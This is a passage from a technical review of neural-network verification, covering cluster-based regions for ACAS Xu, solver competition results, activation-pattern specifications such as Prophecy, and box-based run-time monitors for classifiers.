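The search that used the most common values could also find counterexamples in parts of the cluster that the original Reluplex query had not covered. The plane it searched lies a distance d from the centroid, so Gopinath and colleagues reduced the radius to √(r² − d²) to keep the search inside the Euclidean ball. With r = 0.5 and d = 0.3, the new radius is 0.4, whereas the original Manhattan region extends at most 0.2 within that plane. This wider search was run only on clusters that had already failed, so it was never applied to the 18 verified clusters.

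The experts called the valid counterexamples small-range or border cases, and did not consider them interesting or crucial. Of the four that the preprint illustrates, three are strong turns in the wrong direction, and the fourth is a strong right turn where the advisory should have been clear of conflict. A turn in the wrong direction sounds more serious than the experts judged it to be. A plausible explanation is that left and right are almost equally good in a nearly symmetrical encounter, and the choice between them has to switch somewhere. But the preprint does not give the experts' reasons, so it is hard to know how far to rely on their judgement for other clusters.

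### Splitting a region, or growing one

In DeepSafe, one counterexample leaves a whole region without a full guarantee, even if the network is right in 99% of it. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues keep the part of a region that passes verification. They studied 45 networks, each with 150 ReLUs, for ACAS sXu, a version of the system for small aircraft. Their labels come from the lookup table, so they are independent of the network, unlike DeepSafe's labels for ACAS Xu.

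The method first groups neighbouring grid points that have the same advisory. It then divides each group into boxes, defined by a lower and an upper limit on each input, so that no box contains a grid point with a different advisory. A solver called Marabou checks each box with one query per wrong advisory. If Marabou finds a counterexample, the method cuts the box into four and checks each piece, stopping when a piece spans only 5% of the full range of each input. Any piece that still fails counts entirely as unreliable.

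Irfan and colleagues tested 36,375 boxes, about 1% of the total. The proofs covered 99.66% of the tested volume for the median network and 67% for the worst. The median box took 3 seconds to check, and only 98 boxes needed more than the initial limit of 20 minutes.

Although the figure here is 99.66%, the networks pick the same advisory as the table in only 94.4% of its states. Part of the difference probably arises because the boxes leave gaps between groups, where the advisory changes and mistakes are most likely. A grid point that ends up alone also has a box with no volume, so an error there does not affect the total. The 99.66% is therefore better read as describing the interior of each group.

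One can also let the network determine the size of the region. Chehade, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LEVIS*, start from a point c with an acceptable output and look for the nearest input with an unacceptable one:

minimise ‖x − c‖ subject to f(x) ≤ 0,

where f might be the score of the right label minus the score of a wrong one. The distance to that input is the radius, and every point closer to c is acceptable. This is the "verified radius" of Grese and Pasareanu, found by optimisation. Solving the problem once for each wrong label would give a separate radius for each, and the smallest of these would be the radius within which the label never changes.

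An exact solution gives every ReLU a variable that is 1 when the ReLU is on and 0 when it is off. Chehade and colleagues speed this up by first solving an approximate version without these variables, which settles whether most ReLUs are on or off, and then adding variables only for the rest. On a network with 894 neurons, this cut the time per ball from 10.5 seconds to 1.3 for MNIST, and from 17.5 to 6.0 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

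If the optimiser in the faster method misses the nearest counterexample and returns one farther away, the ball is too large and contains an input that breaks the guarantee. Chehade and colleagues can rule this out only when the ReLUs are in the same states as in the approximate solution. They report an error of 0.004 for MNIST and consider it negligible. But most of their MNIST balls have radii below 0.07, so if the error is a distance, it is more than 5% of a typical radius. Checking a slightly smaller ball with an ordinary solver would show whether the guarantee holds inside it.

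*LEVIS* also moves the centre. One version finds counterexamples on opposite sides of the ball, moves the centre to their average and repeats until the ball touches the boundary in at least two places. On a small power-grid network with three inputs, this gave radii three to nine times those of two simpler methods, one of which kept the centre fixed. Another version starts each new ball near the edge of the last and uses many balls to fill an irregular region. The balls get smaller towards the boundary, so filling the space near it takes a great many.

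Unlike DeepSafe, this approach nearly always produces some verified region, because it shrinks the ball until the guarantee holds, but the ball can end up very small. On MNIST, a radius of 0.07 means that no pixel changes by more than 0.07, or 7% of its range if pixels run from 0 to 1. A ball that small around one handwritten digit is unlikely to contain another person's version of the same digit, so it covers slight distortions of a single image. DeepSafe has the more ambitious goal of verifying a region that holds a whole group of examples, but it failed on MNIST. A sensible compromise would be to use the smaller of two radii, the one that the data support and the one at which the guarantee holds.

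In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues describe listing every region where a property holds as #P-hard. This means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a problem whose individual solutions are easy to check. The paper's guarantees therefore hold only with a stated probability.

### What solvers can handle in 2026

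Reluplex needed hours for many of these queries, but solvers have improved a great deal since. The best current evidence is *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), which reports how 13 tools did on more than 3,600 tasks. Three of the tools solved each of the 186 ACAS Xu tasks within 116 seconds, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Even a deliberately minimal baseline tool solved half of them. One of the three that solved them all was Vibecheck, which came second overall. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

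If DeepSafe's queries are no harder than these, someone could now check every cluster of an ACAS Xu network. Four queries for each of 7,100 clusters, at 116 seconds a query, would take at most 38 days on one machine, or about a day on 40 machines. For networks of this size, solving time is no longer a good reason to stop at the 40 densest clusters. Faster solvers would not have helped with the MNIST clusters, however, because the counterexamples show that the network gives more than one answer in those regions. A proof would require a different network or smaller regions.

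The networks in the competition range from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but size alone is a poor predictor of difficulty. Tasks on the largest network allow changes to anywhere from one pixel to all 150,528 input values, and far more ReLUs stay fixed when only one pixel changes. For a set of small control networks with two to six inputs, the properties must hold across the entire input space. Three tools solved all 12 of those tasks, so a small enough network may not need to be divided into regions.

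Proofs remain hard to obtain for image classifiers, even those trained to make proofs possible. One such network labelled 83.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and 66% had both a correct label and a proof. The proof covered changes of up to 2/255 of the range in each pixel value, which are barely visible. Another network, trained for changes of up to 8/255, had an accuracy of 57%, and only 35% of its test images had both a correct label and a proof. The solver α,β-CROWN, which won the competition overall, ran out of time on 5% of 60,000 such tasks when given 1,000 seconds for each. The competition used 60 of these tasks, chosen to include many of the hardest, and α,β-CROWN had the best result, at 63%.

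Most of these image tasks concern a small neighbourhood of one image. The safeNLP benchmark is closer to DeepSafe because its regions enclose groups of related examples. Each group contains many generated variations with the same meaning as one original sentence, such as a user asking whether they are talking to a machine. A language model turns each variation into a list of numbers, and the region is the smallest box that contains them all. The solver must show that a small classifier gives every point in the box the same label. The classifier has 30 inputs and 128 hidden ReLUs, so it is closer in size to an ACAS Xu network than to the language model that supplies its inputs.

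Solvers also make mistakes. In the competition's main track, α,β-CROWN had one result that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and Vibecheck and PyRAT, the third tool with a perfect ACAS Xu score, had none. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 such results. Ladner and colleagues can test a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, but they usually have no direct test for a claimed proof. They detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or the answer is known in advance. Two benchmarks address this. One encodes logic puzzles with known answers as networks, and the other hides counterexamples where the usual searches tend to miss them.

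Rounding also causes difficulty near the boundary of a region. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both would count as right. In 2026 the input had to satisfy the limits exactly. A tool still got its points if the output missed its condition by no more than 0.0001, but that result could not count against another tool's proof. Many solvers still calculate as if the numbers were exact, while the network runs on rounded ones, so a proof with almost no margin may not hold on the aircraft's computer. Requiring the score for l to exceed the score for l′ by a fixed amount would be a simple safeguard against small rounding errors. Ladner and colleagues give a more general remedy as a long-term goal, requiring solvers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

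## Regions defined by which neurons are active

All ten balls that DeepSafe tried on MNIST contained inputs to which the network gave an unexpected label. A ball is a convenient shape for a solver, but the inputs that a network treats alike rarely form one. One can group inputs by which neurons they activate, rather than by distance.

### Linear pieces and the patterns that join them

The network from the first section has two hidden neurons, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Suppose the inputs can now be positive or negative, and a third neuron computes h₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1). Each of the first two neurons switches on or off along a diagonal through the origin, so the two diagonals divide the plane into four quarters.

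| Quarter | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ | h₃ is on when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | on | off | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ + x₂ > 1 |
| Right | on | on | 2x₁ | x₁ > 0.5 |
| Bottom | off | on | x₁ − x₂ | x₁ − x₂ > 1 |
| Left | off | off | 0 | never |

The third neuron cuts three of the four quarters in two, which makes seven pieces. No neuron switches on or off within a piece, so every value in the network is a linear function of the inputs there.

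The same holds for any ReLU network. Fixing the state of every neuron gives one linear inequality on the inputs per neuron. The inputs that satisfy all the inequalities form a polyhedron, a flat-sided shape that is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) states this result. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) adds that the number of pieces cannot exceed the number of on/off combinations. There can be fewer, as in this example, where h₃ cannot be on while the other two are off.

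An activation pattern can also fix only some of the neurons. The pattern "h₃ is on" leaves h₁ and h₂ free, and it joins three pieces into one region that wraps around the origin on three sides. This region contains (0, 2) and (0, −2) but not their midpoint, the origin. Balls and boxes are convex, so any ball or box that contains both points also contains the origin and extends outside the region. The largest ball around (0, 2) that stays inside the region has a Manhattan radius of just under 1, while the region is unbounded. If the network's label depends only on whether h₃ is on, one guarantee can cover the whole region.

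Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish two kinds of guarantee. An input property fixes whether certain neurons are active, along with every earlier neuron that feeds into them, and its region is always convex. A layer property fixes neurons in one layer only. Its region is convex in that layer's activation space, but in input space it is usually a union of many convex pieces.

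Regions of the second kind can be much larger, as results from an ACAS Xu network show. Of 384,221 labelled inputs, 109,417 followed a single pattern at the fifth of the six hidden layers. For 5,532 of those inputs, Gopinath and colleagues recorded the state of every neuron up to that layer and found 3,600 different patterns, or about 1.5 inputs per pattern. They proved all 3,600, in an average of a minute each, but regions that hold one or two known inputs are little better than balls around single points.

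### Learning a pattern with a decision tree

The number of possible patterns is far too large to search, so the 2019 method learns them from data:

1. Run the network on many inputs. For each one, record which neurons of a chosen layer are on and whether the output has the wanted property, such as a particular label.
2. Train a decision tree on these records. The tree asks a series of questions, each about one neuron, and every sequence of answers leads to a leaf.
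3. Keep the paths that end in a pure leaf, where every training input has the property. The answers along the path form a pattern, and the rule is "if an input follows this pattern, its output has the property".
4. Count the inputs that follow each rule, which is its support, and test the rule on held-out data.
5. Ask a solver to prove the rule for every possible input that follows the pattern.
6. If the solver finds a counterexample, add conditions to the pattern and try again.

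The worked example in the 2019 paper uses the neurons h₁ and h₂ again. A second layer computes ReLU(0.5h₂ − 0.2h₁) and ReLU(0.1h₁ − 0.5h₂), and the network assigns label 1 when the first is larger. The training set has five inputs.

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | Does label 1 win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | off | on | yes |
| (1, −1) | off | on | yes |
| (1, 0) | on | on | yes |
| (4, 3) | on | on | no |
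| (0, 1) | on | off | no |

The tree in the paper gives the rule that the network predicts label 1 if h₁ is off and h₂ is on. The rule holds because, with h₁ at zero, the second layer computes ReLU(0.5h₂), which is positive, and ReLU(−0.5h₂), which is zero.

A tree that tested h₁ first would find a shorter rule, that label 1 wins whenever h₁ is off. This rule fits all five examples but fails at (−1, 0), where both neurons are off, both scores are zero and neither label wins. To repair a failed pattern, the method first takes the known inputs that follow it and adds to the pattern every neuron state in the layer that they all share. Here those inputs are (0, −1) and (1, −1), and h₂ is on for both, so the repair adds "h₂ is on" and produces the true rule. This step excludes none of the inputs that supported the rule. If the proof still fails, a second repair requires every neuron in the layer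 to match its state for one known input, which can exclude nearly all the supporting inputs. If that fails too, the method discards the pattern.

On the ACAS Xu network, tree learning took about 45 seconds per layer and produced 25 patterns. The fifth-layer pattern for "clear of conflict" needed two repairs, after which Reluplex proved it in under five minutes. The proved version specifies the on/off state of 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. The originally learned pattern covered 109,417 inputs, but the proved version may cover fewer.

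Gopinath and colleagues also looked inside the convex regions for boxes that experts could read. In one box, the advisory is clear of conflict if the intruder is 31,900 to 37,976 feet away, in a direction between 1.68 and 2.51 radians, and the aircraft's own speed is between 414 and 507 feet per second. The relative heading is fixed at −2.83 radians and the intruder's speed at 300. Domain experts confirmed that the properties were valid and new to them. But because two of the five inputs are fixed at single values, the box has no volume in the full input space, and a real encounter would almost never match it exactly.

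### How this differs from clustering

Decision-tree learning is supervised, meaning it uses the labels to form the groups. The appendix to the 2019 paper acknowledges this, though it also describes each rule as an attempt to "cluster or group inputs". A leaf is not a cluster, because its members need not lie close together.

The procedure still resembles DeepSafe's. Both split labelled data until each group has one label, then use a solver to check whether the network classifies the whole surrounding region the same way. But DeepSafe's k-means splits the data by position alone, while a decision tree chooses splits that separate the labels. The tree's leaves never overlap, unlike the balls around clusters, which can. A leaf also has no centre or radius, so its region may extend far beyond the data.

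That last difference weakens the same-label hypothesis, which relied on inputs being close together. An input may have the same activation pattern as many examples yet look nothing like them, so the shared pattern is a reason to expect the same output but not to think it is correct.

Grouping by neuron states can bring together related inputs that lie far apart in the input space. Gopinath and colleagues sampled images from the regions defined by their MNIST rules. Images from the convex regions looked alike, while images from the layer patterns showed the same digit written in different ways. Clustering raw pixels could not find groups of this second kind.

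### Prophecy's rules for handwritten digits

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that automates these steps. Its rules can use numerical thresholds as well as whether neurons are on or off, and the tool sends these rules to the solver Marabou. It can also learn rules from recorded activations alone, which allowed a trial on the image-and-text model CLIP.

The main example is a small image network trained on MNIST. The tree learned to pick out the images the network labelled correctly. In the table, precision is the share of images matching the rule that are correctly labelled examples of the digit, and recall is the share of all correctly labelled examples of the digit that match the rule.

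| | Rule for 5 | Rule for 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the layer | 10 | 32 |
| Conditions | 12 thresholds | 15 on/off states |
| Support in the training data | 4,332 | 917 |
| Precision on test data | 100% | 94.7% |
| Recall on test data | 78% | 18% |
| Wrong labels ruled out by the solver | all nine | six of nine |
| Time | 15 seconds | 20 minutes |

For the digit 2, the solver ruled out the labels 4 to 9 but ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3, so the guarantee is one of targeted robustness, covering only the labels 4 to 9. About one in nineteen of the test images that followed this rule was not a correctly labelled 2. Those images don't necessarily refute the guarantee, since an image of a 3 that the network labels as a 2 lowers the precision without being a counterexample.

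The proof for the digit 5 is less impressive than its speed suggests. Its rule applies to the network's last layer, which has one neuron for each digit and appears to hold the scores. The rule requires the neuron for 5 to exceed 2,202.6 and eight of the other nine to stay below 1,800. Only the neuron for 9, whose limit is 2,664, could still have a higher value than the neuron for 5, so the solver had little left to prove. The rule for 2 uses an earlier layer, which is less directly connected to the output, and its proof was much harder.

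Nor does either proof cover every input that follows the rule. Before calling the solver, Prophecy takes the images that support the rule and finds the lowest and highest value of each pixel, and of each neuron in the layer. It then restricts the solver to those intervals. If a rule requires a neuron to be positive, and the supporting images gave it values from 2 to 7, the proof covers only values from 2 to 7. Neurons that the rule leaves free get intervals too. What the solver proved for the digit 5 is

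x within the pixel intervals and layer values within the neuron intervals ⇒ the label is 5.

(The paper prints the comparison of scores in this statement the wrong way round.)

We can roughly estimate how many new images this leaves out. If a new image follows the rule and comes from the same source as the 4,332 old ones, the chance that a given pixel is brighter than in all of them is at most 1 in 4,333, and the same limit applies to its being darker. Across both ends of all 784 pixel intervals, at most 36% of such images should fall outside, and the ten neurons add only half a per cent. Since 78% of the 5s follow the rule, between about half and 78% of all 5s should lie in the verified region. The true share is probably near 78%, because neighbouring pixels vary together and many pixels reach the same maximum.

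When a proof fails on these intervals, Prophecy shrinks the region. It first fixes the layer's neurons to their values on one supporting image and, if the proof still fails, fixes the pixels to that image as well. The last query concerns a single input whose label is already known, so it always succeeds and the procedure is guaranteed to end. As a result, the tool can report a rule as proved when it has confirmed only one image, so anyone who uses the result needs to know at which step the proof succeeded.

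Prophecy can also learn rules for features that people recognise, instead of labels. In *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of analysis on the MNIST and LSC datasets and found higher precision than earlier studies had reported. They measured this precision on data, so it is not a proven guarantee.

### Splitting a proof at a layer

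A pattern in a middle layer can also serve as a stepping stone. Suppose one wants to prove that every input meeting a condition A gives an output with property B. If σ is a pattern at some layer, it is enough to prove two smaller claims:

A ⇒ σ and σ ⇒ B.

The first concerns only the network up to that layer. In the second, the pattern already fixes the states of many neurons, so the solver has fewer cases to consider.

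Gopinath and colleagues tried this on ACAS Xu. In one property, A describes an intruder at least 36,000 feet away, to one side, and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction at high speed, and B is the advisory "clear of conflict". Reluplex took 31 minutes to prove directly that A implies B. All 195 labelled inputs inside A followed the fifth-layer pattern described above, so the pattern was a natural place to split the proof. Proving that the strengthened pattern implies the advisory took five minutes, and proving that A implies the pattern took two. The first of these proofs does not involve A, so one can reuse it for any other property with the same advisory.

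For two larger properties, no single pattern covered all of A. The best one covered 69% of the labelled inputs in one case and 58% in the other. Gopinath and colleagues therefore proved the advisory on the small convex regions of the inputs that followed the pattern, then divided the rest of A into parts and checked those in parallel. For the property on which Reluplex alone had run out of time after 12 hours, the first stage took an hour and the longest job in the second took 2 hours and 10 minutes. For the other, the two stages took six minutes and an hour and a half, compared with five hours for a direct proof. Because the jobs ran in parallel, total computation may not have fallen by as much. The saving matters less for ACAS Xu with today's solvers, but it could still matter for networks that are too large to check in one go.

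Logicians call a statement like σ, which follows from one claim and implies another, an interpolant. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) uses general methods for extracting interpolants from proofs to obtain regions without a tree or a cluster. The method starts from one input s with label c. A solver proves that the statements "the input is s" and "the label is not c" contradict each other. From the proof, the method extracts a weaker condition on the inputs that s meets and that still contradicts "the label is not c", so every input that meets the condition must get the label c.

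On a model of heart-attack risk with 13 inputs and 50 hidden neurons, this took one solver call and 0.04 seconds per patient. A method that widens an interval around each input in turn took 40 calls and half a second. The extracted regions can also have slanted sides, so they can express a relation between age and cholesterol that separate intervals cannot. However, their size depends heavily on the extraction algorithm. One algorithm returned only the starting point. Another needed over 67,000 inequalities to describe an average region on an MNIST network with 200 hidden neurons. Labbaf and colleagues compare the regions mainly by plotting two inputs at a time. They note that these plots make regions look larger than they are, so it is hard to judge how much of the input space the regions cover.

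### One pattern for each label

A decision tree usually produces several rules for a label. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, look for a single pattern per label across all the hidden layers. Their method only needs to count how many of the label's training inputs turn each neuron on. If the share is at least δ, a number chosen in advance, the pattern requires the neuron to be on. If it is at most 1 − δ, the pattern requires the neuron to be off. Otherwise the neuron can be either on or off.

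In their illustration, a network with six neurons classifies 20 points on a plane. For the ten points with label 0, neurons 1, 4 and 6 are always on, neurons 3 and 5 are always off, and neuron 2 is on for two points. With δ = 0.99 the pattern is therefore (on, free, off, on, off, on), while δ = 0.8 would also require neuron 2 to be off. For the points with label 1, neuron 4 is always off and neuron 5 always on, so no input can follow both patterns. (The paper's table prints these two states the wrong way round for label 1.)

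Lowering δ fixes more neurons and makes the region smaller. The figures for the digit 1 in MNIST show the effect on the 1,135 test images of that digit and on images of other digits.

| δ | Images of 1 that follow the pattern | Other images that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

At δ = 0.99, Marabou proved for a network with four layers of 256 neurons that no input following the pattern, anywhere in the input space, gets a label other than 1. Of the 1,135 test images of the digit 1, 959 (84%) follow the pattern, which is the source of the "84% of the data on MNIST" in the paper's abstract. Across all ten digits, 78% of the test images follow the pattern for their own label, from 71% for the digit 8 to 84% for the digit 1, but the proof over the whole input space that Geng and colleagues report is for the digit 1.

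Even so, DeepSafe achieved nothing comparable on MNIST. The label is both proved and correct for 959 images that played no part in choosing the region. For the rest of the region, the proof shows only that the network classifies every image as a 1. Geng and colleagues suggest that the pattern could be a candidate for a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1, but a definition should exclude things that are not 1s, and images of meaningless static may also follow the pattern.

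### Patterns compared with balls

The main argument for patterns is that balls work poorly. Geng and colleagues measure the distance between two images by the largest difference in any one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 2021 solver competition used balls with a radius of at most 0.05, and even the two closest MNIST images of the same digit are much farther apart than that. In one example, a training image of a 1 has a misclassified neighbour at a distance of 0.2, while a real test image of a 1 is more than 0.5 away. Any ball around the training image that includes the test image therefore also includes the misclassified one, however good the solver is.

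One can also combine a ball with an activation pattern and verify only the inputs in the ball that follow the pattern. Geng and colleagues took seven MNIST images for which solvers had found counterexamples within a radius of 0.05. When inputs also had to follow the patterns for δ = 0.99, Marabou proved six of the seven images robust out to 0.3. On CIFAR-10, with δ = 0.9, it proved three of seven images robust out to ten times the original radius, though against only one wrong label per image.

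These results don't make the network more robust. It still misclassifies the same images in the ball, but those images don't follow the pattern, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. The guarantee is useful if the system checks the pattern during operation and has a fallback for inputs that don't follow it. But with a strict pattern, many good inputs will also go to the fallback. On MNIST, only 8% of the test images follow their label's pattern at δ = 0.9.

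### Removing conditions that the proof does not need

The counting method fixes every neuron that behaves consistently, whether or not the guarantee depends on it. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, remove the unnecessary ones. Their basic algorithm, Coarsen, frees each neuron in turn, runs a solver to check whether the guarantee still holds, and fixes the neuron again if it does not hold or if the solver gives no result within five minutes. Every neuron left in the pattern is there because the solver could not confirm the guarantee without it. Testing the neurons in a different order might leave a different, possibly smaller, set. The 2019 paper had used a similar procedure to relax the pattern of a single input.

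For the digit 1, this reduced the pattern from 745 of the 1,024 neurons to 491, and the share of test images that follow it rose from 70% to 98.6%. This took 745 solver calls. A faster version, which frees neurons in random groups, took 27 calls and ended with a pattern of 559 neurons that 94% of the test images follow.

There are reasons to treat these numbers with caution. The starting coverage of 70% does not match the 84% in the earlier paper, although the network and the value of δ appear to be the same. The tables give identical Coarsen results within each of three groups of digits (0, 2 and 7; 1, 3 and 8; 4, 5 and 9), which looks like a copying error. Geng and colleagues also accept a pattern if the guarantee holds only within balls around reference images, and the MNIST results do not separate these patterns from those where it holds throughout. An image can therefore count as covered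 without lying in a region where the guarantee has been proved.

They estimate that removing the conditions makes the region for the digit 1 about a million times larger. In 784 dimensions, lengthening every side of a box by 1.8% increases its volume by the same factor, so the change is smaller than it seems. The share of real inputs that the region covers is a better measure.

ACAS Xu is a clearer example because its regions can be drawn. Geng and colleagues took a two-dimensional slice of the input space for a head-on encounter and measured how much of the "weak left" advisory area each kind of region covers.

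| Regions | Share of the "weak left" area |
|---|---|
| Balls around three reference points | 4.2% |
| A separate pattern for each of the three points and its surroundings | 7.6% |
| One pattern shared by the three points | 10.6% |
| One pattern learned from the whole area | 26.4% |
| The same pattern after removing conditions | 32.4% |

The best pattern covers nearly eight times as much of the area as the balls do, but it misses two-thirds of it. A single pattern requires the same neurons to be active or inactive everywhere it applies, and an area with a complicated outline probably needs several patterns.

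The proof is infeasible for large networks. Geng and colleagues estimated patterns for VGG-19, an image network with 8,192 neurons in the layers they studied, by looking for neurons whose states differ between normal and adversarial images. The patterns rejected every adversarial image in their tests. But the attacks that produced those images were designed only to change the label. An attacker who knew about the check could try to preserve the pattern as well, and without a proof, nobody can rule out that this would work.

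### Newer uses of patterns

Some recent methods give up the proof to handle larger networks. *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) chooses a threshold for each neuron that best separates one label from the rest, keeps the neurons that separate best, and uses a decision tree to condense the results into rules. On four small benchmarks, the rules agreed with the network on 90 to 93% of inputs. The method also works on a small language model that sorts social-media posts by emotion. *LogicXGNN* (2025) similarly combines recorded patterns with a decision tree for networks that process graphs. A rule that agrees with the network nine times in ten may help explain it, but can serve as a premise in a safety argument only if that error rate is acceptable.

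Other work uses activation patterns to speed up proofs. A solver can save time by checking the balls around several images together, as one larger region. But if a neuron is on for one image and off for another, it is undecided in the larger region, which makes the proof harder. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) therefore groups images with similar activation patterns. This is close to ordinary clustering, with similarity measured by neuron states instead of pixels. Unlike DeepSafe, which uses clusters to propose new regions, it uses groups to speed up the checking of balls that have already been chosen.

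*BernBRS* (2026) uses intervals of neuron values instead of on and off, and works backwards from a chosen set of outputs to the inputs that produce them. It keeps a queue of patterns, repeatedly takes those with the largest estimated volume, and splits the ones it cannot yet decide. Cutting the range of each of p neurons into three would produce 3ᵖ new patterns, or 243 for five neurons. The method instead nests the cuts around a narrow central interval, which produces at most 2p + 1 patterns, or 11 for five neurons. It returns one set of regions that bounds the wanted inputs from inside and another that bounds them from outside. The gap between the two is the part of the input space that remains undecided.

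## Boxes around clusters of activations, used as run-time guards

A run-time guard must quickly check whether each new input lies in a region, so the region needs a simple shape. A box records the range of values that each neuron takes, whereas an activation pattern records only whether each neuron is on or off. A box for d neurons needs 2d numbers, and testing a new activation vector takes at most 2d comparisons.

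*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) combined boxes with clustering to build a run-time guard for classifiers. Such a guard can fail by rejecting a correct prediction (a false alarm) or accepting a wrong one (a miss).

### From clusters to boxes

The method works as follows:

1. Choose a layer near the output. Run the network on the training data and record the layer's activations for every input that the network classifies correctly.
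2. Take the vectors of one class and run k-means with k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Stop when one more cluster would reduce the total squared distance to the centroids by less than a chosen fraction τ.
3. Draw the smallest box that encloses each cluster, and repeat for the other classes.
4. In operation, let the network predict a class, then check whether the new activation vector lies in any box of that class. Accept the prediction if it does and reject it otherwise.

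Suppose the total squared distance is 100 with one cluster, 60 with two and 57 with three. The second cluster reduces it by 40% and the third by only 5%. With τ = 0.07, the value Henzinger and colleagues used for three of their four datasets, the procedure stops at two clusters. This rule rarely splits a round cloud of points in many dimensions, because cutting the cloud in half reduces its spread in only one direction. For a bell-shaped cloud of 40-neuron vectors, a second cluster reduces the total by about 1.6%, so the whole class gets a single box.

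The example in *Outside the Box* has a layer with two neurons, h₁ and h₂, and nine training inputs. Each class forms one cluster.

| Class | Activations (h₁, h₂) | Range of h₁ | Range of h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.3, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.4, 0.48), (0.52, 0.48) | 0.3 to 0.52 | 0.45 to 0.51 |
| B | (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.3), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.3), (0, 0.39) | 0 to 0.04 | 0.27 to 0.39 |

The inputs and activations fit the formulas h₁ = ReLU(0.8x₂ − 0.2x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(0.3x₁ + 0.6x₂), which can be used to compute activations for other inputs. The input (0.6, 0.3) gives (0.12, 0.36), which lies in neither box, so the guard rejects it whichever class the network predicts. The input (3, −1) is far from all the training data, but it gives (0, 0.3), the same activations as the training input (0.8, 0.1), so the guard accepts it as class B. Any guard that uses only this layer's values must treat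 these two inputs the same way.

### What the boxes guarantee

The guard accepts every training input used to build the boxes. Henzinger and colleagues make the broader claim that it never rejects a training input, but step 1 leaves out the inputs that the network got wrong. The guard may reject those, which is desirable.

A box is only a candidate region of reliable behaviour. Acceptance does not guarantee a correct prediction, because an input of another class can produce an activation inside the box. The network can also give different labels within one box. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) gives an example in which two inputs of class 1 have output scores of (0.69, 0.61) and (0.79, 0.71), so the network classifies both correctly. The box around them also contains (0.69, 0.71), where class 2 has the higher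 score.

A solver can try to turn it into a verified region. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, describe a proof of the form

v lies in the box ⇒ the remaining layers, starting from v, give no unsafe output.

The solver can ignore the input and all the layers before the box, which makes the problem much smaller for a network that takes images. The guarantee holds only when the activations fall inside the box, which the guard checks at run time. Even then, as with any such proof, the output may be incorrect.

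Henzinger and colleagues make a stronger claim about boxes that have "converged", meaning that no further input from a known class would enlarge them. They state that a guard with converged boxes accepts every correct prediction, so a rejection proves that the input does not belong to the predicted class. This follows almost directly from the definition, since adding a correctly classified input from outside the boxes would enlarge them.

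Nobody can observe convergence, because the next input may change the boxes even if the last thousand did not. The estimate used earlier for Prophecy's pixel intervals applies here too. For one box around 6,000 images and 40 neurons, a new image from the same source has a chance of at most 80/6,001, or 1.3%, of falling outside. With ten clusters the limit rises to roughly 13%, because every box has its own extremes. These limits shrink as data accumulate but never reach zero, and they no longer apply if, say, the camera changes. Boxes that have converged can also miss inputs they should reject, since a box large enough to contain every possible activation has converged but rejects nothing.

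### Tests with unknown classes

Henzinger and colleagues trained networks on only some of a dataset's classes and tested them on every class, to imitate unfamiliar inputs. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing), CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs, and varied the number of known classes from two upwards. They counted any wrong prediction that the guard rejected as a success, including a mistake on a known class. When a network knows two of the ten digits, about 80% of the test images show unknown digits. Few systems in operation would receive so many unfamiliar inputs, so a smaller proportion of their alarms would usually be justified than in these tests.

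An alternative guard rejects a prediction when its softmax probability is below a threshold, here 0.9 or 0.99. It did poorly, especially with few known classes, because networks often give unfamiliar inputs a high probability too. Cheng and colleagues found the same problem when they showed 10,000 images of clothing to a network trained on digits. The network assigned a digit with a probability above 0.95 to about 4,000 of them.

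The other competing method stores the on/off patterns seen in training. Henzinger and colleagues could build it only for a layer of 40 neurons, and ran out of 8 gigabytes of memory on a layer of 84. On MNIST they report 48 seconds to build it and 17 seconds to check 10,000 images, against 8 and 2 seconds for boxes at four layers. The 8 seconds evidently exclude clustering, which their timing table lists as another 159 seconds. With clustering included, boxes were slower to build but faster to run, and running time matters more for a guard. Checking an image against the boxes took under a millisecond on a laptop for all four datasets. The memory problem came from the way the program stored the patterns. Cheng and colleagues describe later work that keeps the patterns in plain arrays and searches them in parallel on a graphics processor.

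To simulate convergence, Henzinger and colleagues added the test images of the known classes to the boxes and then ran the guard on the same images. The false alarms had to disappear because those images were now inside the boxes. The more informative result is that the guard still caught almost as many wrong predictions, which means the boxes could grow to hold the new images without letting in many unknown ones.

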